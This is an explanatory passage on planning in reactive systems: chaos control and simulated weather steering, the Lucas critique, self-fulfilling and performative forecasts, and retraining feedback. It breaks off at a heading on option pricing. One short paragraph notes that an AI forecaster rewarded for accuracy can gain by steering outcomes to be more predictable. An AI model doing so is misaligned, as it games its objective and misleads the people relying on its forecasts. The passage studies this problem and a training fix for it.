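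Sawada and colleagues applied the same kind of test to a realistic weather model with an idealised tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, their method used 100 one-hour forecasts to choose where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea. The most effective places were about 250 km from the storm's centre. Removing moisture there weakened the thunderstorms around the eye, which weakened the cyclone. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the sea. When the researchers restricted the interventions to even fewer places, the storm did not weaken.

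That experiment made the controller's task easier than it would be at sea. The controller used the same weather model that simulated the storm and received very accurate measurements every hour from all over it. The intervention would also have to cut evaporation from the sea by 25% to 50% in places that keep moving. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that anyone could do this.

Huang, Liu and Lall (2026), in *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, report larger effects from interventions made several days ahead. They re-ran three past events with Aurora, an AI weather model, changing the air once in two or three sensitive places before each event. In these simulations, a change made seven days before Hurricane Sandy reached land in 2012 moved its track by about 322 km. Another made the 2021 Texas freeze about 10°C milder at its coldest. A third reduced the moisture carried by a 2022 storm system by about 5%.

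These changes covered small areas, but they warmed the air by roughly 7 to 10°C, which no existing device can do on demand. Aurora is also one of the models in which Selz and Craig found that very small errors don't grow quickly, so it may make the effect of a small change look more predictable a week ahead than it would be in the real atmosphere. Huang and colleagues made each change only once, so the simulated plans were open-loop and could not correct a storm that moved the wrong way.

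### What people have done in the real atmosphere

Attempts to change real weather have been much more modest. In Project Stormfury, which began in 1962, American researchers dropped silver iodide into hurricanes to alter their clouds and weaken the winds. Only a few experiments took place, and the results were inconclusive. In 2017 the SNOWIE field project traced the whole sequence from the release of silver iodide to snow on the ground. Huang and colleagues describe this as the first unambiguous evidence of its kind. China and the United Arab Emirates run large cloud-seeding programmes, and a Japanese research programme aims to show by 2050 that weather control is feasible.

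Cloud seeding changes rain or snow locally, where conditions are already suitable. It does not use the atmosphere's sensitivity to small changes to redirect a storm days later, which researchers have so far done only in simulations.

If someone tried to weaken or divert a hurricane, it would be hard to tell whether the attempt had worked, because a hurricane may weaken or turn on its own. Hoffman and colleagues suggest comparing the treated storm with a probability forecast of the untreated one. This works only if the forecast is accurate enough for the intervention's effect to stand out from the forecast's uncertainty, which again limits how far ahead the intervention can act.

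### When this kind of control works

In the successful experiments, unlike in the atmosphere, the operators could measure the system accurately and often, knew how it responded near the target, and could act before a deviation had grown too large. They also had only a few unstable directions to correct. An unstable direction is an independent way in which a deviation can grow, and the logistic map has one.

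Even in a laboratory, a system can change as fast as the equipment can respond, or faster. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, address this problem by calculating each correction one or more cycles in advance. But this requires a longer forecast, and the measurement error grows in the meantime.

Systems with many unstable directions are harder to control. In a fibrillating heart, chaotic waves of electrical activity spread through the whole muscle, and *Control of Spatio-temporal Chaos in the Heart*, from the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization, explains that controlling them requires many sites. An ordinary defibrillator avoids this problem by shocking the whole heart at once with about 1,000 volts. The atmosphere has storms, clouds and eddies all over the world, each with its own growing deviations, and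 people can intervene in far fewer places.

### What a reviewer would check

A reviewer could check the population manager's plan without predicting the population in any particular year. They could start with the feedback rule, which changes r by 9.3 times the deviation, and then check its operating range: a deviation below 0.011, a change in r of at most 0.1, and measurement errors of at most about 0.003. The rule also assumes that r would otherwise stay at 3.8. If r drifted to 3.9 unnoticed, each correction would miss by about 0.02 and push the population out of range.

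The reviewer also needs to know what happens when control fails. If the manager stops making corrections, the population goes back to fluctuating as it did before. That may be acceptable for a metal ribbon or an insect population, but it could be fatal in a patient's heart, so a reviewer might insist on a backup such as a defibrillator.

A short trial can answer many of these questions if the system is fast and failure is harmless. Garfinkel's team could switch the control on and off and see the difference within minutes. A plan to divert a hurricane can't be tested this way, and its reviewer would also have to consider how it would affect people elsewhere. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of farmers in the American Midwest, who might lose rain they need if a hurricane never reached New Orleans.

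In a chaotic system, the size of an action is a poor guide to its consequences, though reviewers often use it to decide which actions to examine closely. Miyoshi and Sun's larger pushes often failed where smaller ones had worked, and in the rabbit hearts the timing of the pulses mattered more than their number.

Reviewers don't need to worry about every small action. Driving a car disturbs the air and may well change which days are stormy next month, but nobody can foresee how, so it doesn't change the probability of a storm on any given day. A small push deserves closer review when somebody has used a forecast to choose its time and place, because its effects may then be both large and intended. Reviewers therefore need to know how the planner chose an action as well as how big it is.

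## The Lucas critique: policies that change the behaviour they rely on

Unlike a storm, an economy is a reflexive system, because people often know about a plan and change their behaviour in response. A reviewer who predicts a plan's effects from how people behaved before it may therefore be wrong, even with perfect records of that behaviour.

The best-known statement of this problem is the Lucas critique, from Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments forecast spending, investment and employment with equations estimated from past data. These equations summarise decisions, such as how much households spend out of their income or how much a firm produces at a given price. People base those decisions partly on what they expect to happen, including what the government will do. If the government adopts a new policy and people understand it, their expectations change,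 and so do their decisions. The old equations then no longer hold, so forecasts of the new policy's effects that rely on them fail.

The critique is about comparing policies. A model can forecast next quarter's output well under an unchanged policy and still be useless for judging a different one. Lucas praised the short-term forecasts of the time, but noted that forecasters kept them accurate by re-estimating their equations often, rarely using data from before 1947, and adjusting an equation when its recent errors all went the same way. He took these habits as a sign that the relationships the equations described were drifting, partly because people were adapting to changes around them.

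Lucas acknowledged that others had anticipated much of this. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo gave the example of a car tested on a flat, dry road. The tests can show exactly how its top speed depends on the accelerator, but the relation may fail as soon as something in the engine changes. Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that a forecaster needs to know the underlying mechanism if policy is going to change. Leonid Hurwicz added in 1962 that a relation is structural only with respect to the particular changes it survives.

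In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart similarly observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it to control something. He was writing about British attempts to control the money supply, and his observation is now known as Goodhart's law.

### Why steady 6% inflation adds no output

Suppose that a country's output rises above its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected:

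output gap = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Lucas explains why this might happen. When the price of a seller's product rises, the seller can't tell at once whether customers want more of that product or whether all prices are rising. The seller guesses it is a bit of both and produces somewhat more. If all prices are in fact rising, sellers everywhere make the same mistake, and total output goes up.

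Let b be 0.5, and suppose that inflation has long averaged 2%, with random surprises, so people expect 2% every year. When inflation turns out to be 3%, output is 0.5% above normal, and when it is 1%, output is 0.5% below. An economist who plots the data finds a reliable line:

output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1

A planner now proposes to raise inflation to a steady 6%. The line predicts that output will be 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2% above normal every year. The table shows what happens if people's expectations move halfway towards actual inflation each year.

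| Year of the new policy | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output gap predicted by the line | Actual output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | +2% | +2% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | +2% | +1% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% | +2% | +0.5% |
| 4 | 6% | 5.5% | +2% | +0.25% |
| Eventually | 6% | 6% | +2% | 0 |

In the first year the forecast is exactly right, so a short trial would seem to confirm it. If the central bank announced the policy in advance and people believed it, there would be no gain even in the first year. If the bank later went back to 2%, people would still expect 6%, and output would fall to 2% below normal.

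Policy can change b as well. In Lucas's model,

b = β × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here β is how strongly sellers respond when they think their own price has risen relative to others. The variance τ² measures how much individual prices vary around the general level, and σ² measures how unpredictable the general level is. With β = 1 and equal variances, b is 0.5. If the central bank doubled the typical size of its surprises, σ² would quadruple and b would fall to 0.2, because sellers would learn to treat a rise in their own price as weaker evidence that it had risen relative to others. A government that tried to exploit the relation with bigger surprises would therefore weaken it.

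The line in this example is a version of the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment. In the 1960s many economists thought a government could use this relation to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that the trade-off would disappear once people expected the inflation. Economists tested this objection by simulating permanent inflation in large statistical models, which showed a lasting trade-off. Lucas replied that these tests were irrelevant because the models were built on the assumption that the old relation would continue.

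Between 1969 and 1975, US inflation rose from about 5.5% to about 9%, and unemployment rose from 3.5% to 8.5%. According to Lucas, forecasts from estimated Phillips curves were roughly right about the first phase of that inflation but missed the later shift in the curve. The decade isn't a clean test, though, because oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, which would have raised both inflation and unemployment anyway.

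### A tax credit that does more than the forecast

People's expectations can also make a policy stronger than past data suggest. Lucas's example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. In 1967, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments often use a credit to fight a recession, and then they want firms to see it as temporary and buy now instead of later.

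The difference can be large. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and a firm pays 14% a year for capital, the rates Lucas used. If we ignore other taxes, using the machine for a year costs the firm $29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of machines to $90 this year and every later year, so the yearly cost falls by a tenth, or $2.90.

Suppose instead that the credit lasts one year at a time and returns after five years on average. A firm that buys during the credit year pays $90. A year later, when new machines cost $100 again, its used machine is worth $85. Its cost for the year is 90 × 1.14 − 85 = $17.60. In a year without the credit, the cost is $30.70, slightly above $29 because the credit might return and lower the machine's resale value. The temporary credit therefore saves the firm $13.10, about 4.5 times as much as the permanent one.

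If the credit came and went every other year, the ratio would be about seven. Lucas calculated these figures, and he expected smaller ratios after allowing for delays in ordering and installing equipment. He also doubted that anyone could calculate the effect of the actual 1962 credit this way, because it was new and nobody knew how long firms expected it to last.

Lucas concluded that economists can hope to forecast the effects of a stable rule that the public understands, such as a credit that starts automatically in a recession, but not the effects of improvised decisions, because they don't know how people will interpret them.

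### Models built on preferences and technology

Economists responded by building models from "deep" parameters, which policy should leave unchanged, such as how much people value spending now over spending later and how much firms can produce with given workers and machines. The modeller then works out what people would expect and do under each policy. In the inflation example, the modeller would treat β and τ² as fixed and recalculate expected inflation and b for the 6% policy.

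Economists can test whether such parameters stay fixed. Estrella and Fuhrer did so in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, first circulated around 2000, and rejected stability for a model in which people look far ahead. Other economists rejected it for an equation describing firms' investment and for a full model of the economy, both of which were supposed to be immune to the critique.

One likely reason is that some of these parameters aren't deep. In many models, a fixed share of firms change their prices each quarter, but firms would surely change prices more often at 50% inflation than at 2%. Tastes and technology also change for reasons unrelated to policy. The forecast can fail even if they stay the same, because the modeller may be wrong about how people form their expectations. A reviewer who prefers a structural model to a purely statistical one has to trust the modeller's description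 of behaviour instead of assuming that behaviour will stay the same.

### How much the relations have shifted in practice

Economists broadly accept the logic of the critique but disagree about how much it matters for the policy changes that governments actually make.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, compiled every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence in them that supported the critique. They also applied a superexogeneity test to the British public's demand for money. This test identifies when the pattern of policy changed and checks whether the equation for people's behaviour changed too. The result was evidence against the critique, as it had been for many other relations.

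Such a result may mean that people's behaviour did not change, or that the test was too weak to detect the change. To find out which, economists run the tests on simulated economies where they know people respond to policy. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, did this with a model in which the critique mattered a good deal. The superexogeneity test could not detect it in samples as short as those economists usually have.

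In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2002, published in 2005), Rudebusch simulated economies that ran for 30 years under one interest-rate rule and then 30 years under another. The two rules were based on estimates of how the US Federal Reserve behaved before and after about 1980. Rudebusch then fitted a purely statistical model to the simulated data and used a Chow test to check whether its coefficients differed between the two periods. The test rarely found a difference. Rudebusch attributed this mainly to how little the estimated coefficients changed, and noted that the same kind of test does detect changes in the Federal Reserve's own behaviour.

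In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (2006, published in 2010), Lubik and Surico blamed the standard Chow test for missing changes in the coefficients. The test assumes that the unexplained variation stays the same, but in their simulations a tougher policy against inflation cut the unexplained variation in output and inflation by half or more. The noise of the first period can then hide a change in the coefficients. The table shows how often each test detected an actual policy change. All the tests were set to give a false alarm about 5% of the time.

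| Simulation and test | Change detected in the output equation | Change detected in the inflation equation |
|---|---|---|
| Rudebusch, standard test | 6–16% | 4–13% |
| Lubik and Surico, standard test | 3% | 9% |
| Lubik and Surico, corrected test | 17% | 45% |
| Lubik and Surico, corrected test, about twice as much data | 12% | 78% |

Even the corrected test usually missed the change in the output equation. But when Lubik and Surico applied a corrected test to US data from 1960 to 2005, it found changes in the equations for output, inflation and interest rates. The standard test had found no change in the output or inflation equations. They dated the changes to between 1980 and 1983, soon after Paul Volcker took over the Federal Reserve and set out to bring inflation down. The timing fits the critique, but other things changed in those years, including oil prices and financial regulation.

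The two simulation studies also differ in the size of the policy change. Before 1980, by several estimates, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by less than inflation rose. Lubik and Surico kept this weak response, which in their model allows inflation expectations to become self-fulfilling. Rudebusch strengthened it in two of the three estimated rules, because the simulated economy would otherwise have been unstable. When Lubik and Surico tried a smaller change, their corrected test detected it only 16% of the time for output and 23% for inflation.

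Rudebusch also left out changes in the inflation target, calling their effect on the equations obvious. So this evidence that old relations hold up reasonably well doesn't cover raising the target from 2% to 6%.

Larger policy changes seem to have left clearer traces. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith studied wages and prices in Britain from 1857 to 1987 and in the United States from 1892 to 1987. They found sizeable shifts in the wage equations when countries left the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke up in the early 1970s. People could hardly have missed either change, but the first came with a world war and the second just before an oil crisis, which may also have contributed to the shifts.

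### Assessing a new policy from past surprises

More recently, economists have studied when they can assess a new policy without a full model of people's behaviour. Central banks sometimes depart unexpectedly from their usual rule, and economists can measure what follows. In an older method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, economists imitate a new rule by adding one such surprise after another. People in that calculation never expect the next surprise, whereas under a real new rule they would learn to expect the changes and act in advance.

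*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) solves this by combining different kinds of surprise, all on the first day. Some change the current interest rate, and others are news about future rates. The right combination makes people expect the same path of interest rates as they would under the new rule.

In an invented example, a new rule would raise the interest rate by 1 point this quarter and 0.7 points next quarter after an oil shock. Past data contain two kinds of surprise:

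- Surprise A raised the rate by 1 point at once and 0.2 points a quarter later, and lowered output by 0.3% at once.
- Surprise B was an announcement that the rate would be 1 point higher next quarter, and it lowered output by 0.2% at once.

Adding A to half of B gives the required path of 1 point and then 0.7. The predicted fall in output this quarter is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4%. The older method would start with A and add another surprise next quarter, so it would predict a fall of only 0.3% this quarter. It leaves out people who cut their spending today because they know what is coming.

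The method assumes that effects are proportional, so that doubling a change doubles its effect, and that people care only about the path of interest rates they expect, whatever the reason for it. McKay and Wolf show that many standard models satisfy the second assumption, but models in which the public knows less than the policymaker generally don't. Lucas's sellers are an example, because how they interpret a price depends on how the central bank usually behaves. McKay and Wolf also warn that their method is poorly suited to a change in the inflation target, so it couldn't settle the case of 6% inflation.

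It also needs many kinds of past surprise, ideally a different one for every future quarter that matters. McKay and Wolf had two for the United States, one short-lived and one more gradual. With these they could closely imitate four of the five alternative policies they tried after a fall in investment, but not a fixed interest rate.

Later papers set limits on such results. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) compares several methods and shows when they agree, but calls this agreement "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique", since it still matters whether people see a change as a departure from the old policy or as a new policy. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) applies the same limit to its own method, because people would notice if a central bank kept surprising them in one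 direction. It cites the usual defence, that people may take a long time to notice a small enough change. That defence can cover a quarter-point change in interest rates for a few months, but not a change that is large, permanent or announced by the government.

### Would a better forecaster avoid the problem?

A machine-learning model fitted only to the years of 2% inflation would have the same problem. Those data fit two explanations equally well: output depends on inflation, or it depends on how far inflation differs from what people expect. The explanations lead to different predictions only when expectations change, which they never did in those years. Using a more flexible model or adding more years of the same data wouldn't show which explanation is right.

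A forecaster could do better with surveys of what people expect or records from countries with higher inflation. An AI system that had read Lucas might also work out that the extra output wouldn't last. But it would then be relying on a theory of how people behave, which a reviewer would have to judge as they would an economist's.

The same limit affects methods that choose policies directly from past data. *Policy Choice in Time Series by Empirical Welfare Maximization* (2022) distinguishes a one-time choice of interest rate from a change in the pattern interest rates follow. Data from a single regime can inform the one-time choice if people keep expecting the old pattern. To assess a new pattern, the planner also has to know how it would change people's behaviour.

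### Matching the evidence to the plan

A reviewer can therefore ask what people expected in the period the planner's evidence comes from, and whether they would expect the same under the plan. Surveys, wage agreements and long-term bond rates give some indication of what inflation people expected. For the 6% plan, the useful evidence would come from countries where people had come to expect about 6%, however well a model fits the years of 2% inflation.

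Sims objected in 1982 that people rarely take a policy to be permanent and already allow for some changes. If a plan stays within the range of changes they are used to, past relations may be a good enough guide to its effects.

The same check works outside macroeconomics. Suppose a city tests a road toll for one month and traffic falls by 5%. Drivers who know the toll will soon end may just pay it or put off some trips. If they expected it to last, some might change jobs, move house or buy a rail pass, so the long-run effect could be quite different. A reviewer who uses another city's experience as evidence should therefore choose a city whose toll is permanent.

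## Forecasts that alter what they forecast

People respond to forecasts as well as to policies. A forecast that would have been right if kept private may therefore turn out wrong once it is public, and one that would have been wrong may come true.

The best-known example of a forecast that makes itself true is the bank run in Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In 1932 the fictional Last National Bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. People queue to withdraw their savings, others see the queue and join it, and the bank fails within two days because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton contrasted this kind of prophecy with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which have no effect on its orbit.

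A forecast can also defeat itself. If a navigation app reports light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. Or a health agency might predict that an epidemic will overwhelm the hospitals, which leads people to stay at home, and the hospitals cope. The forecast then looks wrong, even if the hospitals would have been overwhelmed without it, so it is hard to tell a self-defeating forecast from one that was simply wrong.

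Self-fulfilling forecasts are equally hard to identify, since a bank that fails after a run might have failed anyway. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) reviews the evidence on American banks before federal deposit insurance. Runs forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals. In the 1920s, state deposit insurance schemes roughly halved the number of suspensions caused by runs, although most suspensions had other causes. But there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's story, the banks that failed were already different from the survivors. Solvent banks kept the confidence of their large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances.

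### When a published forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that people's reactions to forecasts made economic forecasting impossible. A forecaster could try to allow for these reactions, but the corrected forecast would cause new ones, which would require another correction.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, showed that these corrections can end. Their argument uses a reaction function R, where R(f) is the outcome after the forecaster publishes the forecast f. The forecast comes true when R(f) = f. Such a forecast exists if the outcome stays within a bounded range and R is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

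Simon wrote about elections. Suppose 60% of voters would choose a candidate called Adams if nobody published a poll, but some voters sympathise with whoever is behind. For every point by which the published forecast puts Adams above 50%, Adams loses 0.4 points:

R(f) = 60 − 0.4 × (f − 50)

If the pollster publishes 60%, Adams gets 56%. If the pollster publishes 56%, Adams gets 57.6%. But if the pollster publishes 57.1%, Adams gets 57.1%.

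*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the general result with a picture of a square. The forecast runs from 0% to 100% along the bottom, and the outcome runs from 0% to 100% up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. R is a line from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because the outcome can't be below 0%, and ends on or below it, because the outcome can't be above 100%. If the line has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

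A forecaster can know that such a forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If voters reacted only half as strongly to the poll, the right number to publish would be 58.3%, and publishing 57.1% would give Adams 58.6%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

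### No consistent forecast, or several

If the response jumps, there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose every driver in a town uses an app that publishes the chance of a jam on a bridge. If the app publishes less than 50%, they all take the bridge and it jams. If it publishes 50% or more, they all stay away and the bridge is clear. In the picture, R runs along the top of the square and drops to the bottom halfway across, without meeting the diagonal. If the app set each day's forecast to match the previous day's outcome, it would keep alternating between 100% and 0%.

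Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can get round such jumps by choosing between forecasts at random. The app could publish either 49.9% or 50% each morning, depending on a coin flip. The bridge would then jam on about half of all mornings, so in the long run the forecasts would match the frequency of jams almost exactly. Perdomo also shows how to learn such forecasts from data without knowing the reaction function. But they can be useless to the people who read them. Anyone who knew how the app's users behaved could tell for certain from the published number whether the bridge would jam, even though both forecasts put the chance at about 50%.

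A system can also have several forecasts that would each come true if published. Suppose a newspaper forecasts each day what share of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money on Friday. It bases each forecast on what depositors said they would do after reading the previous day's forecast. When the forecast is 20% or less, 5% of depositors plan to withdraw. When it is 60% or more, 95% do. In between, the share rises steadily from 5% to 95%.

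In this example, forecasts of 5%, 32% and 95% would each come true if the newspaper published them. But the 32% forecast is unstable, because near it each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 2.25 points to withdrawals. If Monday's forecast is 35%, the next three are 39%, 47% and 66%, and on Friday 95% withdraw. If Monday's forecast is 30%, the next three are 28%, 22% and 9%, and on Friday 5% withdraw.

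Palacio-Vera notes that when everyone follows the crowd and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can be possible even if a correct private one isn't. Someone forecasting privately about this bank would have to guess which outcome will happen, while the newspaper could bring about the 5% outcome by announcing it.

### Retraining on data that the forecast has changed

Companies regularly retrain their forecasting models on recent data, which reflect how people responded to the previous model. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) studied when this retraining stabilizes. They call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts.

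A simple example is a town that forecasts how busy its Saturday market will be, in per cent above a normal Saturday. Attendance depends on the forecast:

outcome = 10 + β × forecast

β is positive if people like a lively market and negative if they avoid crowds. Each week the town publishes last Saturday's outcome as its new forecast.

| Week | Forecast with β = 0.5 | Forecast with β = −0.8 | Forecast with β = −1.5 |
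|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | −5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 3.3 | −16.3 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 34.4 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 4.1 | −41.6 |
| Forecast that comes true | 20 | 5.6 | 4 |

The forecast that comes true is 10/(1 − β), and each update multiplies the distance from it by β, so repeated updates converge on it only if β is between −1 and 1. With β = −1.5, a forecast of 4% would come true if the town published it, but updates starting from any other forecast move further away from it. In a real market the swings would eventually stop growing, since attendance can't fall below zero, but they wouldn't die out.

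Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining converges if

ε < γ / L

ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes. The loss is the error score that training is meant to minimise, and γ is its curvature, or how sharply it rises as the model moves away from its best setting. L measures how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data change. For squared error in the market example, γ and L are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of β, so the condition is again that β lies between −1 and 1.

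### Accurate forecasts and better-scoring ones

When retraining settles, it reaches a stable model, meaning that no other model would have a lower error on the data this one produces. A stable model may not be optimal, because another model would produce different data and might have a lower error on that data. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it produces.

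The two can differ, as in this example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues. A school forecasts each pupil's chance of passing an exam. The pupils form two groups of equal size, and without forecasts 60% of one and 40% of the other would pass. Teachers put more effort into pupils with high forecasts, so a forecast above 50% raises a pupil's chance by a quarter of the difference from 50%, and a forecast below 50% lowers it by the same fraction.

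| Model | Forecasts for the two groups | Actual pass rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 63.3% and 36.7% | 63.3% and 36.7% | 0.232 |
| Optimal | 70% and 30% | 65% and 35% | 0.230 |

The optimal model's forecasts are off by five points, but it still has the lower error because it widens the gap between the groups, which makes each pupil's result easier to predict. It also causes more pupils in the weaker group to fail.

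In real schools, forecasts of pupils' potential seem to have a modest effect on their performance. Biggs describes experiments in which researchers chose pupils at random and told their teachers that these pupils had high potential. Under the most favourable conditions, 63% of them later scored above the median of the other pupils on an IQ test, compared with the 50% expected if the teachers' beliefs had no effect.

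*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* raises the same problem for AI systems that answer questions about the future. A system rewarded for accuracy can gain by making the outcome more predictable as well as by predicting it better. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson propose a training method that doesn't reward the system for making the outcome more predictable. The method adjusts each forecast as if it had no effect on the outcome, which leads towards forecasts that come true.

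Forecasts can match how often an event happens and also have the worst possible score. In Perdomo's example, an event's chance is always one percentage point higher than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower when it is above 50%. Alternating at random between 50% and slightly more gives forecasts that match the long-run frequency, but their average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Publishing 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01, since the event would then happen 1% or 99% of the time.

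### When the forecast's influence is strong

Perdomo and colleagues' convergence result covers only models that weakly influence what they predict. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers models whose influence may be much stronger, such as one that predicts how long people will watch each video on a platform. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. Hardt assumes that watch time equals β times the prediction plus a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model and might reflect the video's quality.

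The platform can keep retraining under control with regularization, a penalty on large predictions. If δ is the strength of the penalty, each retraining gives

next prediction = (stable signal + β × present prediction) / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever the size of β is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence however strong the influence is.

However, the predictions it reaches are usually wrong. In the market example with β = −1.5, a penalty of δ = 1 makes the forecasts settle at 2.9%. Once they settle, attendance is 5.7% above normal each week, twice what the town forecasts. The consistent forecast, the one that comes true, is still 4%. Hardt shows that the town could find it from three successive forecasts. If the first is 10%, the next two are −2.5% and 6.9%. The second change is −0.75 times the first, and multiplying this by 1 + δ gives β = −1.5. The town can then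 calculate that the stable signal is 10 and the consistent forecast is 4%.

Retraining does preserve the ranking if the model influences every video equally strongly, because the predictions end up proportional to the stable signals. In Hardt's example, even if 90% of a click depends on how the platform ranks an item and only 10% on its quality, repeated retraining eventually ranks items by quality.

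If the influence varies between videos, the predictions can rank them in the wrong order. With δ = 1, the prediction settles at 5.6 minutes for a video with a stable signal of 10 minutes and β = 0.2, while it settles at 6.7 minutes for one with a stable signal of 8 minutes and β = 0.8. A high stable signal also doesn't necessarily mean that the platform should promote a video, since a misleading headline may attract viewers whatever the model predicts.

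### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same market several times to measure how much people's influence on one another affects the result. They put 48 songs by unknown bands on a website where participants could listen to, rate and download them. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers.

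Salganik and colleagues showed one group only the names of the bands and songs, and used this group's downloads to measure each song's quality. They assigned everyone else at random to one of eight "worlds", where participants also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. In the first experiment the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the second they appeared in a list with the most downloaded at the top.

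In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not remove the uncertainty about which songs become hits. Much of the forecasting error therefore cannot be reduced before the first downloads, though early download counts may help later. They expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and media attention also play a part.

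The counts in that experiment were true. For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts ran an experiment in which they reversed the counts partway through, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. But Biggs notes that the very best songs gradually became more popular again. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Van de Rijt describes how this can happen. Some people ignore the crowd and choose what they think is best, which gives others a reason to do the same, until the better option regains the lead.

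The evidence from elections is less clear. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues distinguish a bandwagon effect, in which voters move to the party that is ahead, from an underdog effect, in which they move to one that is behind. Researchers disagree about how strong each effect is. British general elections between 1885 and 1910 can help in studying this because voting took place over many days, so later voters could know the early results. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* reports that researchers still dispute which effect is the norm, and that the answer may depend on the country and on whether people are reacting to polls or to actual votes. A pollster who wanted to publish Simon's self-consistent forecast might therefore not know whether to adjust the raw figure up or down.

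### Reviewing a plan that people will hear about

A reviewer who approves a plan in public also changes what people expect. Suppose a city forecasts that 200 firms will move to a planned business district. Each firm wants to be near the others, so it will come only if it believes the forecast. If firms share an expectation that the district will fill, or that it will stay empty, they will turn out to be right, and the city's approval may decide which happens. The reviewer therefore needs to know what the planner expects both if firms believe the announcement and if they doubt it.

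Some plans are meant to select an outcome. A government that guarantees bank deposits gives people less reason to join a run, and if they trust the guarantee, the government may seldom have to pay. A reviewer can also select a harmful outcome by publishing a forecast. In the newspaper example, a warning that 35% of depositors might withdraw would have started the run, while a forecast of 30% would not.

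Both 5% and 95% would be accurate forecasts for that bank, so the reviewer cannot choose between them on accuracy. The choice affects whether the bank survives or fails, and the reviewer should judge it on that basis. For the same reason, a record of accurate forecasts is weaker evidence of foresight when the planner's announcements helped cause the outcomes.

A reviewer can ask the planner to measure the reaction function. The town could publish its market forecast only in randomly chosen weeks, or vary the number slightly, and compare attendance. But small variations show only how people respond near the present state. If the newspaper published forecasts between 5% and 20%, it would find that depositors ignored them.

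## Financial models that changed their markets

Finance offers unusually good evidence of how using a model can change what the model describes, because traders act on models with large sums of money and exchanges keep records of the prices. The most closely studied case is a formula for pricing options.

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, until a given date. A put option gives the right to sell. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published their formula for an option's value in 1973. Robert C. Merton, whose father described the self-fulfilling prophecy, derived the formula in a different way.

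### Copying an option by trading

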